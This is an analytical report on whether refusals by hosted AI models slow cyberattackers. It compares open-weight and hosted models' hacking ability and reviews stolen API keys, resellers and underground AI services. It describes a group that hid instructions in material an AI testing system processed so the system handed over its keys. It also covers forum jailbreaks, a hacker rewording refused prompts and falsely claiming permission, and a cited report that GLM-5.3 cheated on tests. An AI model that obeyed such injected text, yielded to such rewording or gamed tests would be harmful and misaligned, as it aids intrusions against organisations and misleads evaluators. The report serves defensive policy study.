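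GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone, used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The hacktivist's software switched between keys to blend in with their owners' normal traffic. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign platform. The ShinyHunters affiliates also used a key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks.

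A stolen API key doesn't make a model refuse less unless the key's owner has verified access. Its main advantage to an attacker is protection from enforcement, since a suspension falls on the legitimate customer. The provider also has a reason to hesitate before cutting off a paying business.

The owner of a stolen key can cancel it at any moment. An unexpected bill may alert the owner, or the provider may notice unusual activity, such as a company that normally summarises invoices scanning foreign government networks. Attackers therefore need a steady supply of keys. GTG-50020 got some by hiding instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system processed, which caused the system to hand over its keys. The group then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. It did not reach the model or break into Anthropic's own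 systems.

Many stolen keys end up with resellers, who offer cheap access and replace each key when it stops working. Buyers don't have to steal keys or manage a pool of them, but they have to trust a criminal with every prompt, including any target names and stolen data. Some resellers record their customers' conversations and sell them. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

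Some sellers hide their dependence on mainstream models. Xanthorox, a toolkit sold in criminal forums, was advertised as a private, purpose-built AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Its customers may have thought they had escaped the big providers' refusals and monitoring, but Google disabled all the Gemini accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

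## Comparing open-weight models as a substitute

Xanthorox's customers paid to avoid the big providers but ended up using Gemini. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines does escape the provider's classifiers, logs and bans, but has to accept a weaker model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, and hosted models have consistently performed best. How much a refusal hinders an attacker therefore depends on how much weaker the replacement is and how hard it is to run.

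### The gap in July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with a series of hosted ones. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a hosted model that did about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering, and attacking websites and cryptography. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier,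 both overall and at each of the four levels. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The comparison is least certain for expert work, which attackers find hardest to do themselves, because only eight tasks tested it.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, matching Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

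Overall, AISI found that the two open-weight models trail hosted ones by 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. But the new figure understates how far V4-Pro trails on long attacks. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't one of the best hosted models for cyber work.

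AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Either way, an experienced attacker could do the difficult step by hand and let the model continue, so the stall at step 11 is probably a bigger obstacle for a novice. The network had no defenders or security software, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so all of them would probably do worse against a real company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker who adapted one to a particular kind of target might do better.

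A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in skill. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched hosted models from February. But in April, Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

### Refusals in open-weight models

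Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, usually one involving reverse engineering, but complied after a few retries. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop exploits, although it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. That extra resistance matters little in the long run, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals.

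Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3, which it announced in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring apply only when the model runs on Z.ai's own service.

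GLM-5.3's refusal training doesn't seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has accused it of copying Claude's abilities, so it isn't a neutral judge. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports a similar result from the security lab Irregular, which gave 13 attack scenarios to the official version of GLM-5.3. The model refused none of them.

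A hosted model's measured capability can be much higher than what an attacker can get from it, because evaluators often turn off its outer safeguards to measure its full skill, and an attacker with an ordinary account can't. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol can write most of OpenAI's proof-of-concept exploits, but its default safeguards block nearly all of them. An open-weight model that could write half of those exploits would be much less skilled than Sol but far more useful to an attacker who can't get past Sol's safeguards.

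### What a long attack costs

AISI compared the cost of each open-weight model with that of the hosted model it had matched on the short tasks, using the developers' advertised prices. The last column covers only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Hosted model | Run of 100 million tokens | Average short task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 against $85 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
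| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 against $85 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

GLM-5.2's lower price probably matters little to a criminal who picks a few rich targets, because it saves only $39 per target and a ransom can be thousands of dollars. Price matters more in mass attacks, where runs against 1,000 targets would cost $85,000 on either Opus model, $46,000 on GLM-5.2 and $1,190 on V4-Pro. At V4-Pro's price, even victims who could pay very little might be worth attacking.

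An attacker can also make up for some of a very cheap model's weakness by running it repeatedly. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy 71 runs on V4-Pro. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, 71 runs would give about a 51% chance of at least one success. But if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires, every run will fail. On a real network, the failures might also alert the defenders well before the last run. Retrying is therefore more useful for work that nobody else can see, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws.

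These prices are for the model developers' own services, where the developer can see the prompts, so they don't include what an attacker would have to pay for privacy. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies and notes that real costs may differ.

### Running a very large model in private

The most capable open-weight models are too big to run on an ordinary computer. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model with 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July, has 2.8 trillion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation, but the machine normally still has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory.

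Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. An attacker would need at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load the model. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, that would cost $54 an hour, or about $1,300 a day, even when the model was idle. GLM-5.2, compressed to the same degree, would need at least five chips, costing about $360 a day. The same $360 would buy nearly eight long runs at Z.ai's advertised price, so private hosting would save money only for an attacker who kept the machines busy. Actual hosting costs would be higher than these estimates because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

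A ransomware gang or an intelligence agency could easily afford this. The attacker also needs someone who can set up the model, connect it to hacking tools and keep it running through a long job. Hugging Face's responders ran GLM-5.2 during an emergency, but they work for a company that runs models as its business. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, saying hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take so much expertise and computing power.

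Renting avoids most of this trouble but again exposes the attacker to some monitoring. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 for its customers receives every prompt and can log it, screen it or close the account. The attacker can look for a host that does none of these things, or one in a country whose police are unlikely to help the victim. An attacker who rents only the chips and installs the model on them keeps the prompts away from any AI provider. The cloud company would still have an account, a payment record and some network data, though criminals could use stolen accounts for this too.

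Attackers leave the fewest traces when they run an open-weight model on their own hardware. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that investigators then struggle to connect an attack to any particular model, because the only records are on the attacker's machines.

### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful yardstick because Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, from the much stronger one that Glasswing partners received in April. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found the April version about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90%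 range of 3 to 13 months. The April version's clearest advance was in writing exploits, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

That distinction helps explain some premature headlines about GLM-5.2. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in its headline that the model had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". The comparison rested on tests for one type of flaw, in which a website lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. GLM-5.2 scored roughly 39% on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. Finding these flaws is useful, but taking over a network requires much more, and GLM-5.2 had stalled about a third of the way through AISI's network.

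In a joint assessment with AISI, which CAISI published in July and updated in August, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an open-weight model could take over a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access. TechInformed confirmed that Moonshot AI later released the weights.

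Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The difference between one success in ten and three could easily be luck, but the exploit results are much clearer. CAISI and AISI gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best models turned an average of 20 into exploits that let an attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 produced no such exploits. In Anthropic's own tests, which Epoch AI cites, Mythos Preview could often write exploits of this kind, so Kimi K3 was clearly behind it.

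It is much harder to judge whether GLM-5.3 is an adequate substitute. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits by itself. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the same results more cautiously. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, goes further in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He stands by an earlier statement that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos Preview threshold "by all measures", although he says he isn't a cyber expert. He cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox.

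Two broader measures suggest that GLM-5.3 still fell short. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it scored about as well on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best hosted models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Since GLM-5.3 was announced in mid-August, the comparison is with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

The other measure is Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Even if it had completed those three on every attempt, its success rate would have been only 23%, and its true rate was probably well below that because a scenario counted after a single success. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark, and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. The comparison assumes Irregular used scenarios of similar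 difficulty each time.

When Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs, GLM-5.3 often recalled the original code from its training and could use it to spot the change. Recalled code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. An attacker who needs a flaw in unfamiliar, private software wouldn't have that help. Hosted models also recall code, so this affects how to interpret the scores more than it affects the gap between open-weight and hosted models.

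On this evidence, no open-weight model had matched the April version of Mythos Preview in every area by early December 2026. GLM-5.3 had come close at writing exploits, Mythos Preview's greatest strength, but not at completing long attacks. For an attacker who can already plan an intrusion and only needs the exploit, GLM-5.3 may be nearly as good.

Hosted models had improved by then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult simulated network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that AISI had hardened this network and, unlike in The Last Ones, hadn't planted a route through it. Someone whom GPT-6.2 Astra refuses in December therefore loses much more capability by switching to GLM-5.3 than the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview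 suggests. If GLM-5.3 matches hosted models from January or February, it is 10 or 11 months behind by December, though a better open-weight model may have replaced it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported in June that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expected to have an open model that rivals Fable before the end of the year.

### Evidence that attackers switch

Good evidence that attackers switch to open-weight models would be a case in which investigators saw an attacker running one, preferably after a hosted model had refused. Most of the public evidence is weaker, consisting of attackers talking about open-weight models or experts inferring that attackers use them.

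Researchers at Google Cloud and Accenture have made the most direct claim that threat groups are turning to open-weight models to get around the guardrails on frontier ones. Cybersecurity Dive reported their comments, made to reporters at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, asked why an attacker would want to work "in a place where you could potentially be observed". The article doesn't identify a group, a model or an attack, and Hultquist's question is about motive. Google's researchers may well have seen such cases, since the company investigates many intrusions, but the claim is informed inference until Google publishes one.

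Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. Axios also saw screenshots in which some of them described getting the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. The discussions show that criminals noticed the model quickly and cared about its refusals, but not that any of them used it against a victim. Baker also said that much of the AI-written malware and exploit code in real attacks wasn't very good.

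Investigators observed attackers using AI in several 2026 incidents but haven't publicly identified the models. In the JadePuffer case, which the cloud security company Sysdig investigated, one hacker had AI agents carry out most of a ransomware attack, including writing the exploit, stealing data and negotiating with the victim. The agents rewrote a piece of exploit code in 31 seconds. Sygnia described a lone attacker who used AI to do weeks of work in 72 hours while attacking a cloud system, and Elastic found partly AI-written malware in a fraud against Mexican financial organisations. Any of these attackers could have used an open-weight model, a jailbroken hosted model or a stolen account.

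When a report names the model, it's usually a hosted one, such as Claude in the ShinyHunters intrusions or Gemini in HONESTCUE. Anthropic and Google wrote those reports from their own records, so the reports don't show that attackers prefer hosted models. No provider would have such records of an attacker running GLM-5.3 on a private server. The lack of a well-documented switch to an open-weight model is therefore only weak evidence that switching is rare.

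Walton has observed that hackers still favour Claude and ChatGPT, which is some evidence that using open-weight models instead isn't yet the norm, at least among the criminals his company sees. Attackers' mistakes may provide better evidence. Axios noted that early AI-assisted attackers had left servers exposed and prompts inside their malware, either of which could reveal the model they used.

### Underground AI services

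Attackers who can't run a large model may be able to buy access from someone who can. Meredith Burkart of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon told Axios that underground markets sell jailbroken frontier models, home-made models and tools that make sophisticated attacks easier to launch. It is much less clear how well these products work or how many of them run on open-weight models.

Sellers' descriptions are a poor guide to whether attackers have switched to open-weight models. In 2025, De Gregorio cited Xanthorox as a specialised model that ran on private infrastructure, as its sellers advertised. It actually ran on hosted models, so it was evidence that attackers still used them. GTG-50021's fake Claude access shows that sellers can also deceive buyers in the other direction, so an attacker may have switched to an open-weight model without knowing it.

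Better open-weight models could change this market, but forecasts of how are inferences, and they differ. Roye Bass, an analyst at Halcyon, said attackers could download GLM-5.2 and build their own tools for phishing and fraud instead of buying malicious models, jailbreak prompts and stolen keys from other criminals. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a new black market in hosting near-frontier open-weight models. Both could be right, since a skilled group might run its own model while less skilled attackers pay for access to someone else's.

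A hosting service like the one Saxe describes would remove attackers' need for their own hardware and expertise, the two main obstacles to switching. It would also put many attackers' prompts on one criminal's servers. If the operator kept logs, police who seized those servers could learn what every customer had been working on.

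## Estimating how much refusals slow attackers

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much cyber refusals slow real attackers. The public evidence comes from attackers whom providers caught, tests of models, a randomised trial and counts of exploited flaws. Researchers collected most of it to answer other questions. Estimating the slowdown from this evidence is easier if we separate four things a refusal could do to an attacker.

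| Effect | What to compare, with and without the refusal |
|---|---|
| Delay | The date on which the attacker succeeds |
| Added cost | The money and working hours the attack takes |
| Lower capability | The hardest target the attacker can break into |
| Greater chance of detection | The share of attackers whom a provider, a victim or the police identify |

The delay from a refusal is the extra time an attacker needs compared with the same attacker getting answers from the same model. Suppose an intrusion takes 2 days with the best hosted model, 10 days with an open-weight model and 40 days by hand. If the hosted model refuses and the attacker switches to the open-weight one, the refusal adds 8 days. Comparing the hosted model with manual work would give 38 days, which overstates the delay by 30 days.

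### An upper bound on the delay

An attacker who wants what a hosted model refuses to provide can get it in three main ways. They can find a working bypass, steal or borrow an account with fewer refusals, or wait for an open-weight model that does the job equally well. If these take *B*, *A* and *O* days from the first refusal, then

delay ≤ min(*B*, *A*, *O*).

The delay may be shorter than this, because the attacker might do the work by hand or find another developer's hosted model with weaker safeguards. The bound assumes that the attacker knows which route is fastest and keeps trying. If they give up instead, the refusal has prevented the attack.

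Suppose attackers would need 60 days to find a bypass and 200 days to steal access, and an equally good open-weight model will be released in 150 days. The delay is at most 60 days, and making accounts harder to steal wouldn't change that. If the provider improves its classifiers so that a bypass takes 300 days, the limit rises only to 150 days, because attackers can then use the open-weight model. No single provider can delay attackers beyond the release of such a model, however good its classifiers are.

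Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. If open-weight models trail by the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured, an open-weight model should match it between 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027. An attacker first refused on launch day would therefore wait at most 4 to 7 months, while one first refused on 9 September would wait only 1 to 4 months.

The other two routes could have been faster. Amazon's researchers found a bypass within days, but in the reported tests it gave them nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it doesn't count as a working bypass here. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, so for them *A* was roughly zero. The criminal group GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a pre-release Claude model, and Anthropic says they all failed.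 The bound was probably a few months for most attackers, but a lucky or well-connected attacker could have had no delay.

### Why the gap may not hold after a jump

The gap in months between hosted and open-weight models is a good forecast only while both improve at similar, fairly steady rates. The hosted models that AISI matched to open-weight ones were all released by February 2026, before the jump in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

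The scores after that jump were far apart. On ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while American frontier models averaged 76.2%, according to Forkast. The Decoder still judged that Kimi K3's results fitted the 4-to-7-month pattern. Irregular also found a short lag on its long attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on them at the end of 2025, hosted models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had solved some by July. But a first success shows only limited ability, and Irregular still found that the best hosted models were clearly better at keeping a long operation going.

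Mythos Preview is a better test because enough time has now passed. If the gap were seven months, it would have closed during November. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within about five months, but only at writing exploits. So the same jump may have given defenders about five months against attackers who needed only an exploit, and more than seven months against attackers who needed a model to run the whole intrusion.

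Refusals might also lengthen the gap by slowing open-weight developers, if those developers improve their models partly by training on hosted models' answers. Zhipu's failed attempt to collect Fable's cybersecurity answers suggests that this can happen, though Zhipu then turned to other American models.

A lag can be roughly converted into lost capability. AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model 4 months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and a model 7 months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, so the loss after April was probably larger.

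### The absence of Fable and Mythos cases

The most suggestive evidence that refusals work is that Anthropic's September report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic pointed out that these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

However, because of the 19-day suspension, attackers could use Fable on only about 65 of the 274 days that the report covers. If each of the six cases in the report's cyber section had begun on a random day, and every attacker had used Fable whenever it was available, there would still be about a 20% chance that none of the cases involved it. If only 30% of attackers had chosen Fable when they could, the chance would be about 64%. On these assumptions, Fable's absence from the six cases is weak evidence.

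Anthropic's statement is much stronger evidence if it covers everything its investigators found, not just the published cases. The report's wording allows either reading. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, or roughly 150 in any 65 days. If one in 20 of those users had worked on Fable, there should have been about seven cases, and finding none by chance would be very unlikely.

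There are other explanations besides the short exposure:

- Price may have put some attackers off. Anthropic first planned to charge subscribers separately for Fable from 8 July, then extended their access after a backlash, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported. From 20 July, only the more expensive plans included it, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*. Price matters less to someone using a stolen key.
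- Older models may have been good enough. Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. They relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, phishing and other familiar methods. But GTG-50020's pursuit of a pre-release model suggests that at least some criminals think a better one is worth the trouble.
- Anthropic may have missed some misuse. It published the report in September, so its investigators had only weeks to find an operation that began in August.
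- Fable's own design may have hidden some attackers. Because Opus 4.8 answers flagged cyber requests, an attacker who chose Fable might have done all the harmful work on Opus, and Anthropic might have counted the case as an Opus one.

The last possibility is consistent with the safeguards working, since the attacker would have had help only from the weaker model. Given Zhipu's retreat from Fable, the safeguards are probably one reason for the absence of cases, but the published figures don't show how much they contributed. Anthropic could narrow this down by reporting how many accounts repeatedly triggered Fable's cyber classifiers and what those accounts did in the following week.

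### Attackers who were refused and left

A provider's misuse reports describe people who stayed on the service and got caught. Suppose 1,000 attackers try a model. It refuses 700, who leave, and the provider later catches 100 of the 300 who stay. The provider's records would look the same whether all 700 gave up or all 700 were now running GLM-5.3 on rented chips.

Now suppose better classifiers drive away 900 attackers, and the provider still catches a third of those who remain. It would catch 33 instead of 100, which would look like success even if all 900 had carried on elsewhere. Case reports can instead make refusals look useless, because almost everyone in them found a way to get some help.

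Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' own machines, which were running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Unlike a single provider's records, these logs can show what someone did after a refusal even if they switched to another company's model. They leave out attackers whose machines Talos couldn't examine, who may be the more careful ones.

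One such record includes a count of refusals, which is rare. The research group OALABS obtained a copy of the working files of a hacker in Addis Ababa, who launched attacks from a computer he had broken into. He had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague instructions that showed little skill. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, the hacker toned down the wording, insisted he had permission, and got his answer.

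Those refusals can't have delayed him by more than a few hours in total. He was also careless enough to edit his CV on the hacked machine, which is how OALABS learned his name. The case is strong evidence that the older safeguards could fail almost completely against an unskilled but persistent attacker. It doesn't show how well the newer ones work, because both models date from late 2025, before Anthropic began to block high-risk cyber requests automatically.

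### What criminals say on forums

Cybercrime forums include people who failed, complained or switched to another tool, so they are a useful check on the providers' reports. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) selected 97,895 AI-related discussions, dated November 2022 to December 2025, from a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. They analysed about 3,200 of these discussions closely and later extended the work to July 2026.

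After late 2024, forum members complained that bypasses for the main chatbots had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days to a week. Many turned to bypasses for open-weight models running offline, which keep working because nobody updates the model. Hughes and colleagues describe these models as slower, far less useful and demanding to run. They conclude that guardrails add enough friction to hinder novices from using AI for crime on a large scale. In 2026 they found that bypasses had become more elaborate and that more sellers were cheating customers with fake access to Claude.

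This is probably the best public evidence that refusals make attackers do more work. If a bypass lasts a week, a novice has to keep searching for, buying or asking for new ones. But this doesn't show that refusals prevented many attacks. The same forums also offered unrestricted "Dark AI" chatbots, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices succeeded with those either. Users complained that the tools couldn't produce working code without expert guidance. So for many beginners in 2023 and 2024, the main obstacle was their own lack of knowledge combined with the model's limited ability, and a free ready-made script was a better option than any chatbot.

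Public forums don't show what closed groups or states do, as the researchers acknowledge, and successful criminals may keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had given hackers a large advantage, guides and tools based on it would have started to circulate. That seems reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but a skilled group with a profitable method has good reason not to sell it.

### Controlled studies of uplift

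A randomised trial avoids the selection problem, because chance decides who gets help. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned one from RAND, a research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

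Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical training. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think this suggests that the models helped novices get started and stay motivated more than they helped throughout the attack.

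Half of the participants with AI (about 39 people) had requests refused, and 40% of those (about 16) needed three or more follow-up requests. The researchers concluded that this made participants less efficient, but the trial didn't measure by how much. Its AI group used models that refused some requests, so the measured uplift is what remained after the refusals. Measuring how much the refusals reduced uplift would have required a third group using the same models without refusals.

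A second RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026), gave the same exercises to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each exercise in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. They needed only simple prompts, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the first study, people using 2025 chatbots mostly failed the harder exercises even with eight hours to work on them. The second study had no control group and its targets had no defenders, but the change is too large to dismiss. A refusal could now deprive a novice of far more help than it did in the first study.

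Hacking competitions offer larger samples. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams with AI agents completed significantly more of them than 958 human-only teams did. Teams chose whether to use AI, so better or keener teams may have been more likely to use it. SecurityBrief UK reported that in a benchmark by Hack The Box, the contest's host, the speed benefits appeared among higher-performing teams. In RAND's first trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more. It remains unclear who benefits most, and the answer may depend on whether people are using a chatbot or directing an agent.

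Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would suit the missing experiment because they are the same model with different safeguards. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use Fable, Mythos, an open-weight model or no AI, and have them attack a simulated network. Comparing the Mythos and open-weight groups would show how much switching to an open-weight model slows an attacker. Comparing the Mythos and Fable groups would show how much refusals slow an attacker who keeps using Fable and tries to get around them.

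### Before and after a new classifier

Researchers could also compare attackers' behaviour before and after a provider changes its safeguards. Anthropic's updated classifier for Fable 5 might have been a good opportunity, but its published success rate comes from tests of the classifier, and Anthropic gave no figures for how attackers responded. Fable had also been public for only three days before the suspension, so there is almost no earlier behaviour to compare against.

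The introduction of automatic blocking on Opus 4.7 in April 2026 would be easier to study. Anthropic could take accounts it later banned and check how many moved back to Opus 4.6, how many stayed on Opus 4.7 and how many stopped using its models. A sudden return to Opus 4.6 would be evidence that blocking pushed attackers to an older Anthropic model. The accounts that stopped would be ambiguous, because some attackers would have moved to another company and others to a new account.

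Researchers might learn more from prices. Hughes and colleagues suggest that changes in what criminals charge for bypassing image models' guardrails could indicate how well those guardrails work. Researchers could also track prices for cyber bypasses and verified accounts, though they would have to exclude the many sellers of fake access. If the price of a working bypass doubled after a new classifier appeared, while prices for other criminal services stayed level, the classifier would probably have raised attackers' costs.

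### Counts of exploited vulnerabilities

If AI were helping attackers a great deal, one might expect them to exploit more flaws. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which the security company VulnCheck first saw evidence of real attacks in the first half of 2026. These were equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, compared with 1.9% a year earlier.

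In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) checked whether more discoveries of flaws were leading to more exploitation. So far, they mostly weren't. The number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of exploited flaws grew by 10%, according to The Next Web. Attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate.

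These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI had already caused a surge in exploitation, but they can't show whether refusals prevented one. The share fell mainly because researchers published many more flaws, which would have happened whatever attackers did. VulnCheck also counts a flaw once whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000, and its count can miss intruders with stolen passwords, who may not need a flaw. Models' skills, their safeguards, open-weight releases and the speed of patching all changed during those months, so a change in the total can't be attributed to any one of them.

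The same problem affects more alarming evidence. In October 2026, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert took it as the moment AI's cyber risks started to materialise, and noted reports that incident responders were under strain. The disclosures might have resulted from refusals failing, but they might equally have come from defenders using AI to find and report old flaws.

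### Whether restriction still matters

The case for restriction is that it gives defenders time. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open-weight models as a window in which defenders with access to the best hosted models may act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. OpenAI's "defender's window" is much the same idea. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, accepts the argument in his newsletter *Import AI 465* but stresses that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and openly available models is shrinking.

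Uren thinks the time for restriction has passed. In Lawfare and the security newsletter *Seriously Risky Business*, he argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, that anyone can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model, and that even hosted models can't distinguish a criminal from a penetration tester without more context. He says the Ethiopian hacker could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own computer, and to focus on securing systems.

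For routine attacks he is probably right. RAND's agents solved its exercises with Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.2 had matched that model on AISI's short tasks by June, so refusing similar help now would delay a capable attacker very little. His argument is weaker for the hardest work. He concedes that Kimi 2.5 was worse than hosted models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that open-weight models couldn't yet run fully automated campaigns. The strictest refusals on Fable and Astra are meant to keep attackers from using those abilities.

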